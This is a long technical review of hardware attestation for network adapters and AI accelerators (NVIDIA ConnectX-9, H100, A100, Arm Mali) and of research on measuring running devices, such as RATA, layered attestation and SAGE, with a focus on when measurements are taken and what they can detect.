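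The current ConnectX-9 list has 51 entries, 31 of which are reserved. NVIDIA publishes reference values for 16 of the remaining 20. The other four are two hashes of the hardware configuration, the minimum security versions and the details of any debug token. One of the hardware hashes is specific to the individual adapter, which would explain why NVIDIA cannot publish a common value for it. A verifier that uses only NVIDIA's file would not detect a change in these four entries, but an owner could record them when the adapter is new and compare them later.

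### Two bits that record a past change

Entry 14 in the ConnectX-9 list shows how a device can record recent history with only a few bits. It covers three kinds of token, which appear to be permissions that unlock support or debugging functions. Each kind has one bit for "applied since last reset" and another for "currently in use".

Suppose a technician uses a debug firmware token for an hour. That token has bits 2 and 3 of the entry, which have values 4 and 8.

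| Time | Event | Applied since reset | In use | Value of entry 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Adapter starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:00 | Technician applies the token | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 11:00 | Technician stops using the token | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 12:00 | Verifier requests a report | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 13:00 | Adapter resets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At noon the verifier sees a 4, whereas a device that reported only current use would look normal. NVIDIA's reference value has every bit clear, so the verifier rejects the adapter until the next reset. That is a sensible default, since someone with debug access could have changed other things. NVIDIA specifies the same bits and the same clean value for the older ConnectX-7, and its *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* does so for a switch chip.

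The weakness is that the reset at 13:00 clears both bits. If the technician used the token to make a lasting change, such as rewriting a stored setting, that change could remain after the reset has erased the record of the token. The verifier would then need some other measurement to detect the change.

SPDM has a standard measurement with bits that record whether debugging is active now, whether it has been active since the last reset, and whether invasive debugging has ever been active since the device left manufacturing. Devices don't have to support all of these bits, so a second set shows which ones a device reports. A verifier has to read both sets, because a 0 for past debugging doesn't rule it out on a device that doesn't keep that record.

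### Forbidding changes

A host can also request that a device not change. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) extends PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and cards such as accelerators. It lets a confidential virtual machine give a card direct access to the virtual machine's protected memory.

1. The host asks the card to lock an interface, meaning the part of the card that it will assign to the virtual machine. The card then freezes the security-relevant settings of that interface.
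2. The virtual machine obtains the card's measurements and a report on the locked interface, and decides whether to accept them.
3. If it accepts them, the interface starts work.
4. If someone later changes a locked setting, the card puts the interface into an error state, and it loses access to the protected memory.

This addresses the kind of fault behind Fabricked, where settings that a check relied on could still change after the check. In its lock request, the host can also ask the card to refuse firmware updates while the interface is locked or running. The card's report on the interface shows whether the card is refusing updates. The virtual machine should check the report because it does not trust the host to have made the request.

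If updates are refused during a job, the firmware hash taken at boot should stay accurate until the job ends, at least with respect to official updates. But all the interfaces on a card usually share the same firmware, so one customer's long job could delay a security fix for every other customer on the card. Some operators will probably avoid the option for this reason.

### Flags in reference values and certificates

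It is also useful to know whether a device is designed to take any measurements after boot. NVIDIA distributes its reference values in the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) format, which the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing. The format has an optional flag, is-runtime-meas, which indicates that the device measures a component after loading it into memory. DICE certificates can contain the notRuntimeMeasured flag described earlier, which has the opposite meaning.

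Software that compares the two has to invert one of them and should treat a missing flag as unknown. NVIDIA's published measurement tables have no column for the flag, so a customer cannot tell from them which ConnectX-9 entries the adapter measures at runtime.

The flags in a CoRIM file come from the manufacturer and describe how approved firmware should behave. Those in a DICE certificate come from an earlier layer of code, which issues the certificate before the layer it describes has started. Malware that arrives later cannot rewrite a signed CoRIM file or an existing certificate, so a verifier can rely on both as statements about the design, but neither can show that the device is still following that design when the verifier checks it.

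The reports could also include similar statements. The Open Compute Project's signed format for evidence from datacenter devices builds on Concise Evidence, which is closely related to CoRIM.

### The device's firmware sends the signals

NVIDIA describes SPDM measurements as coming from the adapter's root-of-trust firmware, and its ConnectX-7 release notes call the feature "Firmware Based Attestation Flow". This design is normal, but it means that an attacker may have modified the same code that reports changes.

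Suppose the alteration at 11:00 affects the firmware that answers SPDM requests. The altered code can store the approved hash and return it whenever a verifier requests a fresh measurement. It can set MEAS_FRESH_CAP to 1, send no events and report every debug bit as clear. If it can use the signing key, its replies will pass signature checks.

The outcome is better if the attacker controls only some other part of the chip. A separate security processor could read the main firmware from memory, hash it and sign the result without relying on the main firmware. The ConnectX-9 list has separate entries for the firmware of a component named PSC and for the network firmware, which suggests a similar division. To judge how much protection this gives, a customer would need to know which processor computes each hash and whether the network firmware can interfere.

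| Signal | Official update | Attacker alters other firmware in memory | Attacker alters the firmware that measures and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh measurement | New hash | New hash, if the device rereads that memory | Approved hash, if the attacker wants |
| RequestResynch or ended session | Notice to the requester | Probably none | None |
| MeasurementChanged event | Notice, if the device supports it | Notice only if the device looks for changes itself | None |
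| Extension log | New entry, if the device logs updates | Probably no entry | No new entry, and old ones are safe only if hardware protects the running hash |
| TDISP update refusal | Update blocked | No effect | No effect |

Most of these signals work well for official updates, where the device takes part in the change and detects it. Only a fresh measurement has a good chance of revealing a change that bypasses the update process, and only if the attacker has not compromised the code that takes the measurement.

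A verifier should therefore act on any notice of change, but treat the absence of a notice as little evidence that nothing has changed. A fresh measurement is more credible if the verifier first checks the boot-time hash of the firmware that takes it. If the device booted at 09:00, an approved hash shows that it started with trustworthy measuring code. Whether that code was still trustworthy at noon depends on how well the chip protects it while it runs. The manufacturer has to explain this protection because no SPDM field reports it.

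## What do AI accelerators measure, and when?

NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) briefly states that hardware stops anyone from modifying the datacenter GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. If that works, the attacker in the earlier example could not alter the accelerator's firmware at 11:00, and the hash from 09:00 would still describe it at noon. Customers have to trust NVIDIA's claim. The white paper accompanied an early-access release and warned that early software might not support everything the paper described.

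*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studies the system from outside because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the GPU's firmware. The researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the driver and the GPU, then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

They tested only the H100, which belongs to the Hopper generation, the first to offer confidential computing. For the newer Blackwell generation, they relied on the driver's code, which suggests that a different security processor can start the firmware there, so some details of their results may not apply to newer GPUs. In release notes from August, NVIDIA (2025) lists two Blackwell products that support confidential computing with one GPU per virtual machine, and calls that limit temporary. NVIDIA also describes its B200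 and B300 systems as supporting confidential computing across up to eight GPUs.

### From power-on to accepting work

Confidential computing is a mode that the host switches on, and it takes effect only after the GPU resets. During that reset the GPU wipes its memory. On an H100, the sequence then runs as follows:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, starts from ROM code. The ROM code checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware. On some boards a separate chip outside the GPU checks it as well.
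2. The virtual machine starts and loads NVIDIA's kernel driver. The driver supplies two firmware images for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU, and places them in ordinary, unprotected memory.
3. The FSP copies the first image, checks its signature and lets it run. That image copies the second one into the GPU's memory and checks it in turn.
4. During this start-up, the driver and the GSP open an SPDM session and agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it to protect the different channels between the virtual machine and the GPU.
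5. A verifier supplies a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report of its measurements.
6. If the report passes, the user or the operator's management software marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept work.

The GPU also blocks most of the host's access to its control registers. To test this, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space in steps of four bytes, with the mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these locations do. The scan only read them, so it does not show whether the host can change any of them while the GPU is working. This matters because Fabricked depended on settings that AMD's processor had left writable.

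According to NVIDIA, a GPU does not become ready automatically after attestation. A person or program has to decide to set that state with a separate command. The August release notes say that in developer-tools mode, which opens the GPU to performance profiling, the ready setting is already on when the GPU starts, even though the GPU will fail attestation. A key server should therefore check the attestation report and not accept "ready" as a substitute.

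### How a verifier checks the report

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, much as DICE does. It uses the fused private key to certify the attestation key. Nertney adds that the GPU generates the attestation key deterministically at every full chip reset. A GPU that restarts with the same firmware should therefore get the same key.

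The verifier first follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's instead. It also checks with an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates.

The report has 64 records, each of which can hold a hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card). The verifier uses these versions to download two signed files of reference values, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver, and compares those values with the records.

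Because the reported version determines which reference file is used, old firmware with a known flaw will still match the file for its version. NVIDIA can prevent this by revoking that file's certificate. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users whose driver or VBIOS file has a revoked certificate to move to another version. A customer who wants to exclude a flawed version before NVIDIA revokes the certificate has to set a minimum version, as with AMD's microcode.

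These checks do not show when the GPU computed each hash. Deriving the attestation key requires measuring some firmware at start-up, and NVIDIA's verifier checks that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the report. As with the ConnectX network adapters, they match whether the GPU hashed its firmware again or repeated the value from boot.

It is also unclear which of the GPU's processors takes the measurements. An NVIDIA conference talk attributed attestation to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents attribute it to another security processor, SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable if the attacker is on the host, but a customer worried about a bug in the GSP's firmware would still want to know which processor hashes it.

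### What the report covers and leaves out

NVIDIA's use of the word "driver" can be confusing. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes compiling and loading a modified kernel driver on a confidential virtual machine. The user expected the comparison with NVIDIA's driver reference values to fail, but it passed.

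According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, which runs on the main processor, where the GPU cannot inspect it. The "driver" reference values are therefore for the firmware that comes with the driver and runs on the GPU.

| Item | Covered by the GPU's report? | Where else a customer could look |
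|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Yes | |
| Fuses | Yes | |
| Firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Yes | |
| Debug status | Yes | |
| Kernel driver | No | The virtual machine's own attestation and Secure Boot |
| Programs and models running on the GPU | No | Measurements of their files inside the virtual machine |
| A change after measurement | Only if the GPU measures that item again | |

The kernel driver is a serious omission because it negotiates the shared secret with the GPU. A malicious driver could pass that secret to the host, which could then decrypt the data sent between the virtual machine and the GPU while the GPU's report continued to look normal.

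Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends turning on Secure Boot to cover this, so that the virtual machine loads only GPU drivers signed by the maker of its operating system. Secure Boot checks the driver when it loads, so someone who gains control of the kernel later could still alter the driver in memory. The Dartmouth researchers' login program has the same limit. The forum user suggested Linux's IMA or dm-verity, but these check files and would not detect a change in memory either.

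The report does not identify the program or the model that the GPU is running. A customer who wants that evidence has to measure the files in the virtual machine before sending them to the GPU, or use separate techniques to check GPU programs as they run.

Unmodified firmware can also receive manipulated input. The driver sends commands to the GSP through shared memory that the host can read and write. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and driver encrypt the contents of these messages but not the surrounding information, such as the pointers that mark the next message to read. A malicious host might change those pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, and this would not alter a firmware hash. The researchers describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and reported it to NVIDIA.

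### What NVIDIA means by "runtime measurements"

NVIDIA's documents often state that a report contains "runtime measurements". This is a weaker claim than saying that the GPU hashed its firmware while running, though a reader could easily confuse the two.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results its attestation software can return. One result, measres, is a success if the runtime measurements in the report match those in the reference files. But NVIDIA prepares and signs the reference files in advance, so they cannot contain anything a customer's GPU measured while working. "Runtime" here seems to label a set of values and doesn't indicate when the GPU computed them.

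In describing an older verification tool, NVIDIA contrasts the "runtime measurements" in the report, which came from the particular GPU, with "golden measurements", the reference values that the GPU should have. Both sets of values could date from start-up.

The DICE and CoRIM flags described earlier use similar words in a different sense, in which a runtime measurement is one that a device takes after loading code into memory. NVIDIA's measres result shows only that the values in the noon report were correct, but a customer who read it in that sense would conclude that the GPU had examined the firmware in its memory at noon. The claims list has an entry confirming that the random number matched, so a verifier can tell that the report is recent, but it has no entry for the age of a measurement. The SPDM freshness bit would be more informative, if the verifier can obtain it from the GPU.

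### The mismatch at measurement 9

A recurring fault on Google Cloud gives some indirect evidence about when the H100 takes its measurements. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, posted on the issue tracker for NVIDIA's attestation tools, lripoll96 describes the fault on a confidential virtual machine with one H100 and Intel's TDX. After a reboot, the GPU failed attestation because the measurement at index 9 no longer matched its reference value.

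The fault appeared whether the user or Google had started the reboot. Rebooting again did not help. Attestation passed only after the user stopped the virtual machine completely and started it again from Google's console.

Google Cloud now lists the problem as a known issue, recommends the same full stop and restart, and says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA. Neither the user nor Google gives a cause.

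The most likely explanation is that the GPU does not fully reset when the virtual machine reboots. The guest operating system restarts and reloads the driver, but the GPU may still hold state from the previous session that affects record 9.

Alternatively, Google may start the virtual machine on a different server with a different GPU after a full stop. The mismatch would then disappear for the customer, while the first GPU might still have the fault. The workaround succeeds in both cases, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

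In either case, record 9 changed after the first successful attestation, even though the customer had not installed new firmware. The GPU must have recomputed or updated that value around the reboot. Some records may date from the last full reset, and others may change whenever the driver starts the GPU.

### A reboot is not a reset

At least four different events might count as restarting a machine with a GPU:

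| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's operating system reboots | The user has to mark the GPU as ready again, but the mismatch at record 9 stays |
| The customer stops and restarts the virtual machine | The mismatch clears |
| The host changes the GPU's confidential-computing mode | The GPU resets, wipes its memory and adopts the new mode |
| The whole GPU chip resets | The GPU generates its attestation key again |

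As the first row shows, a reboot resets only part of the GPU's state. Google Cloud instructs users to set the ready state after every reboot, so a reboot undoes some of the GPU's preparation for work.

If an operator reboots only the virtual machine to get recent measurements, the driver reloads and the report carries a new random number, but some of the GPU's measurements might still be weeks old. The operator should ask the cloud provider which action resets the physical GPU.

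The distinction also affects cleaning up after an attack. Rebooting the virtual machine would remove malware from the guest's memory. But if an attacker had got past the hardware protection that Nertney describes and altered the GPU's firmware, the reboot might not remove the altered firmware.

### The cost of a false alarm

If there is a mismatch, NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide advises users to make sure that the GPU started in production mode with supported versions of the driver and VBIOS. If the mismatch persists, the guide says to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes.

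That is good advice for a real attack, but following it for the fault at record 9 would mean giving up a working GPU after an ordinary reboot. The affected user was renting spot capacity, which is cheaper, but Google can take it back at any time. Someone who stops such a machine may have to wait for another GPU, and a job without a saved checkpoint will lose its progress.

A legitimate repair has also caused false alarms. NVIDIA can fix some Hopper GPUs with faulty memory, without returning them to the factory, by permanently switching off the bad memory channels. The repair changes fuses that the GPU measures. NVIDIA warns that with drivers older than r550.127.05, a repaired GPU may fail attestation because the reference values do not allow for the change. Restarting would not help. The owner has to install a newer driver with reference values that cover repaired GPUs.

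The two cases look alike to a verifier. Each produces a signed report with a valid random number and mismatched measurements, as might a successful change to the firmware or fuses. Telling them apart requires knowing NVIDIA's advisories and the machine's recent history.

An operator who sees the same false alarm every week may decide to ignore record 9. That would be risky because the operator wouldn't know what had changed or in which component. NVIDIA's reference files for GPUs give the records generic names, such as Measurement_1, and don't explain what each one covers. For its ConnectX network adapters, NVIDIA publishes a table of what each record covers. A similar table for GPUs would let operators judge which mismatches they could tolerate.

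Until then, a safer policy is to withhold keys, stop and restart the virtual machine, and request another report. If the second report passes, the customer can continue. A pass does not prove that the first mismatch was harmless, particularly if the customer has moved to a different GPU, so the failed report is worth keeping.

### Firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs

NVIDIA's driver leaves firmware in memory that the host can alter, which is safe only because the GPU checks the firmware's signatures before running it. Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, show what can happen without such a check.

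A Mali GPU contains a microcontroller that schedules work and manages access to memory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the ordinary operating system loads this microcontroller's firmware from a file, and that nothing verifies it cryptographically. In an attack named MOLE, an attacker who controlled the kernel replaced the firmware as the GPU started, then used it to read memory that Arm's trusted execution environment was supposed to protect. The altered firmware could copy out more than 40 MB a second and change the results of AI models without any outward sign.

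Hasan proposes a defence named FAARM. It relies on the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, which the ordinary operating system cannot alter. When the driver wants to load firmware, the secure monitor takes over:

1. It hashes the firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature over the hash and a short description that includes the version number.
2. It rejects the firmware unless the version is higher than the last one it accepted.
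3. It writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory.
4. It locks that memory against changes and records the new version number.

The lock addresses the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Without it, the driver could overwrite approved firmware right after the signature check. On chips that cannot lock the memory in hardware, the secure monitor would instead check the firmware again at the start of each secure session. This measurement is more recent than one taken only at boot, but an attacker might still change the firmware during a session.

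The published steps do not specify that the secure monitor copies the firmware into protected memory before hashing it. If the firmware stayed in memory that the driver could write to, another processor core could swap it between the hash and the copy, much as a malicious disk can supply Linux with different data on a second read. Gu and colleagues describe the H100 as copying each image before checking it.

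The version rule is also too strict. Taken literally, it would reject the current firmware the next time the GPU started, because its version would only equal the recorded one. Accepting an equal version would fix this and still block older versions.

### What FAARM's evaluation measured

Hasan timed the procedure over 100 runs:

| Step | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature check | 1.34 ms | 0.05 ms |
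| Lock | 0.22 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Both | 1.56 ms | 0.06 ms |

The paper's conclusion gives 1.34 ms for checking and locking together, but according to its measurements, the check alone takes that long. Hasan puts the overhead at less than 2% of GPU initialisation time. This is true for either figure if initialisation takes at least 100 ms, which is an assumption in the paper and not a measurement.

The prototype was a software emulation run in Google Colab, an online service for running code, rather than on a Mali GPU, and it used ordinary files in place of secure storage. The times were therefore measured on a cloud server's processor. A phone's processor could be slower, and larger firmware would take longer to hash. Even so, a one-time check at start-up could take ten times as long without most users noticing, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

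The security results are weaker. The emulation rejected every tampered image and every older version, in 50 attempts each. Hasan also lists overwriting the firmware after the check, the attack the lock is meant to stop, among those FAARM blocks, but the table of success rates has no row for it. Even if the emulation did block it, that would show only that the program follows its own rule. The lock has not been tested on a real Mali GPU against a hostile kernel, and Hasan acknowledges that the design needs validation on hardware.

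In its present form, FAARM also gives a remote verifier no evidence that it has stopped the device from loading bad firmware, because Hasan leaves signed reports to future work. A company deciding whether to send its model to such a device would have to trust that the secure monitor had worked correctly.

### Other kinds of accelerator

Researchers have also designed confidential computing for other AI chips, including intelligence processing units and neural processing units. Gu and colleagues note that designers of these chips generally have more freedom to change the hardware than researchers who work with commercial GPUs. That freedom could allow better measurement of a running device, but it also means that someone adapting an H100 verifier to another chip cannot assume that the chip measures the same components or repeats its measurements at the same events. A buyer should ask the manufacturer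 for a list of what the chip measures and which event triggers each measurement.

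## What can measuring a running device detect?

In the earlier example, a second firmware hash by the accelerator at noon should reveal the 11:00 alteration, but only if the attacker has left it in place and cannot interfere with the hashing. Researchers have studied four ways to measure a running device: hashing its memory again, recording every write to its program memory, measuring the layers of a system in a fixed order, and checking how a program executes. Most of this research used microcontrollers, small circuit boards and ordinary computers rather than AI accelerators.

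### Memory that changes during hashing

Hashing a large memory takes long enough for its contents to change. *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, by Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, reports that hashing 100 MB on an ODROID-XU4, a single-board computer, took about 0.9 seconds, and hashing the full 2 GB took about 14 seconds. If other software writes to memory during that time, the hash may describe a state that the memory was never in.

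Malware can exploit this. Suppose a device hashes the first half of its memory and then the second half, and malware can interrupt it in between:

| Step | First half of memory | Second half of memory | What the device reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved contents | Malware | First half |
| 2 | Malware | Approved contents | Nothing, while the malware moves |
| 3 | Malware | Approved contents | Second half |

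The final hash matches the reference value, although the malware was on the device throughout. A harmless update can cause the opposite error. If it replaces both halves between steps 1 and 3, the device combines the old first half with the new second half, and the hash matches neither version.

Carpent and colleagues call a result temporally consistent if it matches the memory's actual contents at some moment t:

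`result = F(contents of memory at time t)`

The device's memory is measured with a hash or a similar function that uses a key. To catch malware that moves around, it is enough for the result to match the contents of memory at a single moment, at any point during the hashing, because such malware is always somewhere in memory. Malware that erases itself once the hashing starts is harder to catch, because it may be gone by any later moment, so the result has to match the contents of memory when the hashing started.

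### What locking costs

A device could stop all other software until it has finished hashing. Carpent and colleagues give the example of a fire alarm, which would not check its sensor during that time. On a chip with several processors, stopping other software on one of them is also not enough, because another processor can still write to the memory.

Their alternative is to lock memory, which makes it temporarily read-only while other software keeps running. They compare several schemes:

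| Scheme | When memory is locked | When the result is accurate | Catches malware that moves | Catches malware that erases itself during hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | Never | No guaranteed moment | No | No |
| Full lock | All of it, throughout | Start to end | Yes | Yes |
| Decreasing lock | All of it at the start, with each block released after hashing | Start | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing lock | Each block from the time the device hashes it | End | Yes | No |
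| Copy, then hash the copy | All of it, while the device copies it | Start until the copy is complete | Yes | Yes |

The locks themselves add little time. On an I.MX6-SabreLite, another small board, hashing 96 MB took about 4 seconds. With memory divided into 1 MB pages, locking added less than 0.1% to that time. Copying added about 8% and needed spare memory as large as the region being hashed.

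The bigger problem with locking memory is that programs that need to write to it have to wait or stop, unless the device abandons the hash. The device could instead leave memory unlocked and restart the hash whenever something changes, but ordinary software might then change memory so often that the hash never finishes.

A device can also keep the memory locked after it finishes hashing, for example until a key server has acted on the report. This would close the time-of-check to time-of-use gap for that memory but would block writes for longer.

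These schemes assume that the attacker controls ordinary software but not the hashing code or the locks. The prototype relied on seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs apart. Most kernels have no such proof, and an attacker who controlled the kernel could remove the locks.

Locking also doesn't help detect malware that leaves before hashing starts. To check the hash, a verifier needs to know what the memory should contain. Program code has a reference value, but working data changes unpredictably. The device can send the verifier a copy of that data or erase it before hashing, but copying is practical only if the data is small, and erasing only if it is unimportant.

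### RATA: recording the last write

Malware that detects an attestation request may have time to erase itself before the device starts hashing. In *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) give the example of sensors that measure a city's energy consumption. Malware could falsify the readings all day and restore the approved program just before the daily check.

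Their design, RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance), adds a small circuit that monitors the processor's memory signals. It works as follows:

1. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time.
2. Software can read the stored time but cannot change it. If software tries, the circuit resets the device.
3. The stored time is part of the memory that the device covers in its report, so malware cannot substitute another time without invalidating the report.
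4. The verifier compares the stored time with the last change it authorised.

Suppose malware overwrites a sensor's program at 11:00 and restores the original at 11:30. At noon the program matches its reference value, but the stored time of the last write is 11:30. If the verifier authorised no change that morning, this time shows that something is wrong. The malware cannot erase itself without updating the stored time, because erasing is also a write.

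Someone could instead reprogram the device over a cable, but that requires a restart, and the circuit updates the stored time at every restart. A restart without reprogramming therefore also looks like a change.

Many microcontrollers have no trustworthy clock, so a second version of RATA stores the verifier's random number instead of the time. After a write to program memory, the circuit waits for the next genuine request and stores that request's number. Tuesday's report will still contain Monday's number if nothing has written to program memory since Monday's check, and Tuesday's number if something has, though the verifier cannot tell when. The device must authenticate each request, or malware could submit Monday's number again to hide the change.

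Unlike Caliptra's journey measurement, RATA's record covers writes that bypass the official update process, but it reflects only the latest change and does not show what changed.

### The cost of RATA, and what it saves

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built RATA into an open-source version of the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller, on a reprogrammable chip. They combined it with VRASED, an existing attestation design. In this table, lookup tables are the chip's basic logic units.

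| Design | Lookup tables | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller alone | 1,849 | 692 |
| With VRASED | 1,862 | 698 |
| With VRASED and RATA, using a clock | 1,875 | 702 |
| With VRASED and RATA, without a clock | 1,919 | 725 |

Even the clockless version needs only 3.8% more lookup tables and 4.8% more registers than the microcontroller alone. RATA adds no running time, because the circuit works in parallel with the processor. A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, proved that the circuit follows its rules.

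RATA can also make attestation faster. Once a verifier has accepted the full contents of program memory, it only needs to know whether they have changed since, so the device can attest to the stored record alone, which is 32 bytes long in the clockless version. This takes about a tenth as long as attesting to 4 KB of program memory, and the speedup grows with the size of the memory. The device needs to attest to the full memory again only after a write.

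The record can also help with malware that moves between devices and leaves each one before its turn to be checked. A verifier can work out when a whole group was clean:

`clean period = latest "unchanged since" time to earliest request time`

Suppose three devices have been unchanged since 08:00, 09:00 and 09:30, and the verifier sends its requests at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02. All three were in an approved state from 09:30 to 12:00, so malware could not have been on any of them during that time. If the unchanged periods do not all overlap, the verifier cannot rule out that malware moved from one device to another.

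RATA was designed for microcontrollers, which typically have one core and about 64 KB of memory. It depends on the device running code only from program memory. Malware stored elsewhere must then be copied there before it can run, and the copying leaves a trace. RATA does not detect attacks that misuse the existing program by corrupting its data, because they do not write to program memory.

### Why the order of measurements matters

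A server has several layers of software, and a compromised lower layer can falsify measurements of the layers above it. For example, a program that hashes a file gets the file's contents from the operating system kernel, so a compromised kernel can give it false contents. Paul Rowe of the MITRE Corporation developed a formal model of how an attacker can exploit such dependencies. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to a working Linux system.

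In the model, the system can measure a component, and the attacker can corrupt or repair one. The measuring program detects a corrupted target if the program and everything it depends on are uncorrupted. Otherwise, the attacker can make the measurement look acceptable. Software searches for every sequence of events in which the system measures a corrupted component but all the evidence looks acceptable.

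Suppose an attacker wants to hide an altered configuration file, and the system measures both the file and the kernel:

| Order of measurement | What the attacker has to do | When the attacker must corrupt the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| File, then kernel | Corrupt the kernel so that it hides the altered file, then repair it before its own check | At any time before the file check |
| Kernel, then file | Let the kernel pass its check, then corrupt it before the file check | Between the two checks |

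If the system checks the file before the kernel, the attacker can take weeks to break into the kernel and only has to be quick when undoing the change. If it checks the kernel first, the attacker has to break in between two measurements that may be seconds apart. Thomas and colleagues consider this much harder because exploiting a flaw usually takes longer than undoing a change. They therefore recommend measuring each layer before the layers that depend on it.

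This order does not stop an attacker who has prepared a fast attack and can launch it when an attestation begins. Thomas and colleagues exclude such attackers from their model.

### A Linux system built in layers

The test system passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive, rewrite, filter and send each message. Linux access rules stop messages from skipping a step, and IMA, which checks files as Linux opens them, blocks altered versions of the programs. A new set of processes handles each message, so a malicious message that takes over one process cannot affect the next message.

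The kernel runs continuously, so the system has to measure it again, using the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM). LKIM checks the kernel's loaded code and important data structures, such as the table of functions that programs can call. An attacker usually has to change the code or one of these structures to keep control of a kernel.

Slides by Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, in *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, set out the order of an attestation:

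1. LKIM measures the kernel.
2. The system hashes the access rules.
3. It hashes the configuration files.
4. It hashes the four programs.
5. The TPM signs the results.

The TPM uses the signing key only if its registers show an approved boot. One signature therefore covers both the start-up measurements and the new ones.

In the 2026 paper, Thomas and colleagues tested the system on a desktop computer with a four-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. An attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM took 5.05. They then repeated attestation every 15 seconds and measured the effect on other work:

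| Workload | Without attestation | Attestation every 15 seconds | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email messages in 10 minutes | 84,060 | 82,956 | 1.3% |
| Web server requests per second | 9,846 | 9,652 | 2.0% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 775.5 s | 793.6 s | 2.3% |

The paper lists 0.7% for the web server, but that figure matches the result for attestation every 30 seconds. Either overhead is small for a computer that spent more than a third of its time attesting. The test used a software-emulated TPM, and a physical one would probably sign more slowly.

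In attack tests, LKIM detected a malicious module in the kernel, and a separate check detected altered access rules. But the researchers confirmed that an attacker who controls the kernel can turn IMA off. The attacker could then replace LKIM with a program that always reports a healthy kernel. LKIM also gets its information from the kernel it is measuring, so malware written to deceive it might succeed. Thomas and colleagues' formal search found no remaining attacks once they excluded attackers with the specialised knowledge to write such malware, fast attackers, and attackers who can alter the hardware or start-up firmware.

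Running LKIM outside the kernel would address the weakness. Older versions ran in a separate virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP might offer another way, because it can divide one virtual machine into privilege levels and let LKIM read the kernel's memory without depending on the kernel. Thomas and colleagues describe this design but have not built it.

Even then, the system would not detect an attacker who takes over the kernel and repairs it between attestations. In the current version, such an attacker could also copy the secret that gives access to the signing key and use it later.

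### SAGE: a checksum against the clock

Timing-based attestation needs no secret in the hardware. The verifier sends the device a small program and a random number, and the program computes a checksum over its own code. The verifier checks both the checksum and how long it took. If an attacker alters the program, either the checksum should be wrong or faking it should cause a delay.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to NVIDIA's A100, a datacenter GPU from the generation before the H100. The verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the same machine, because network delays would hide the small timing differences.

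The checksum program occupies all the GPU's processing units and as many registers as possible, so malicious code cannot run alongside it without slowing it down. The program reads its own code in an unpredictable order, so an attacker who has altered part of that code has to intercept every read and supply the original contents whenever a read reaches the altered part.

If the answer is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key. The checksum program then starts the customer's GPU program directly, leaving no opportunity to substitute another. From then on it accepts only commands authenticated with the key.

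The timing was precise enough to detect a single added instruction. The checksum took an average of 0.4941 seconds over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. With one do-nothing instruction added, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. About 0.5% of runs of the unmodified checksum also exceed the limit and have to start again.

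That test left out a SAGE defence against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the program while computing the checksum over an untouched original. The program can rewrite one of its own instructions in every round, which forces the attacker to spend time making the same change in two places. But the A100 has no instruction that makes it reload changed code, so the program has to be large enough to push the old code out of the GPU's cache. The GPU then wastes time waiting for instructions.

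| Version of the checksum | Time on the GPU | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time to compute the expected answer on an AMD processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 0.49 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
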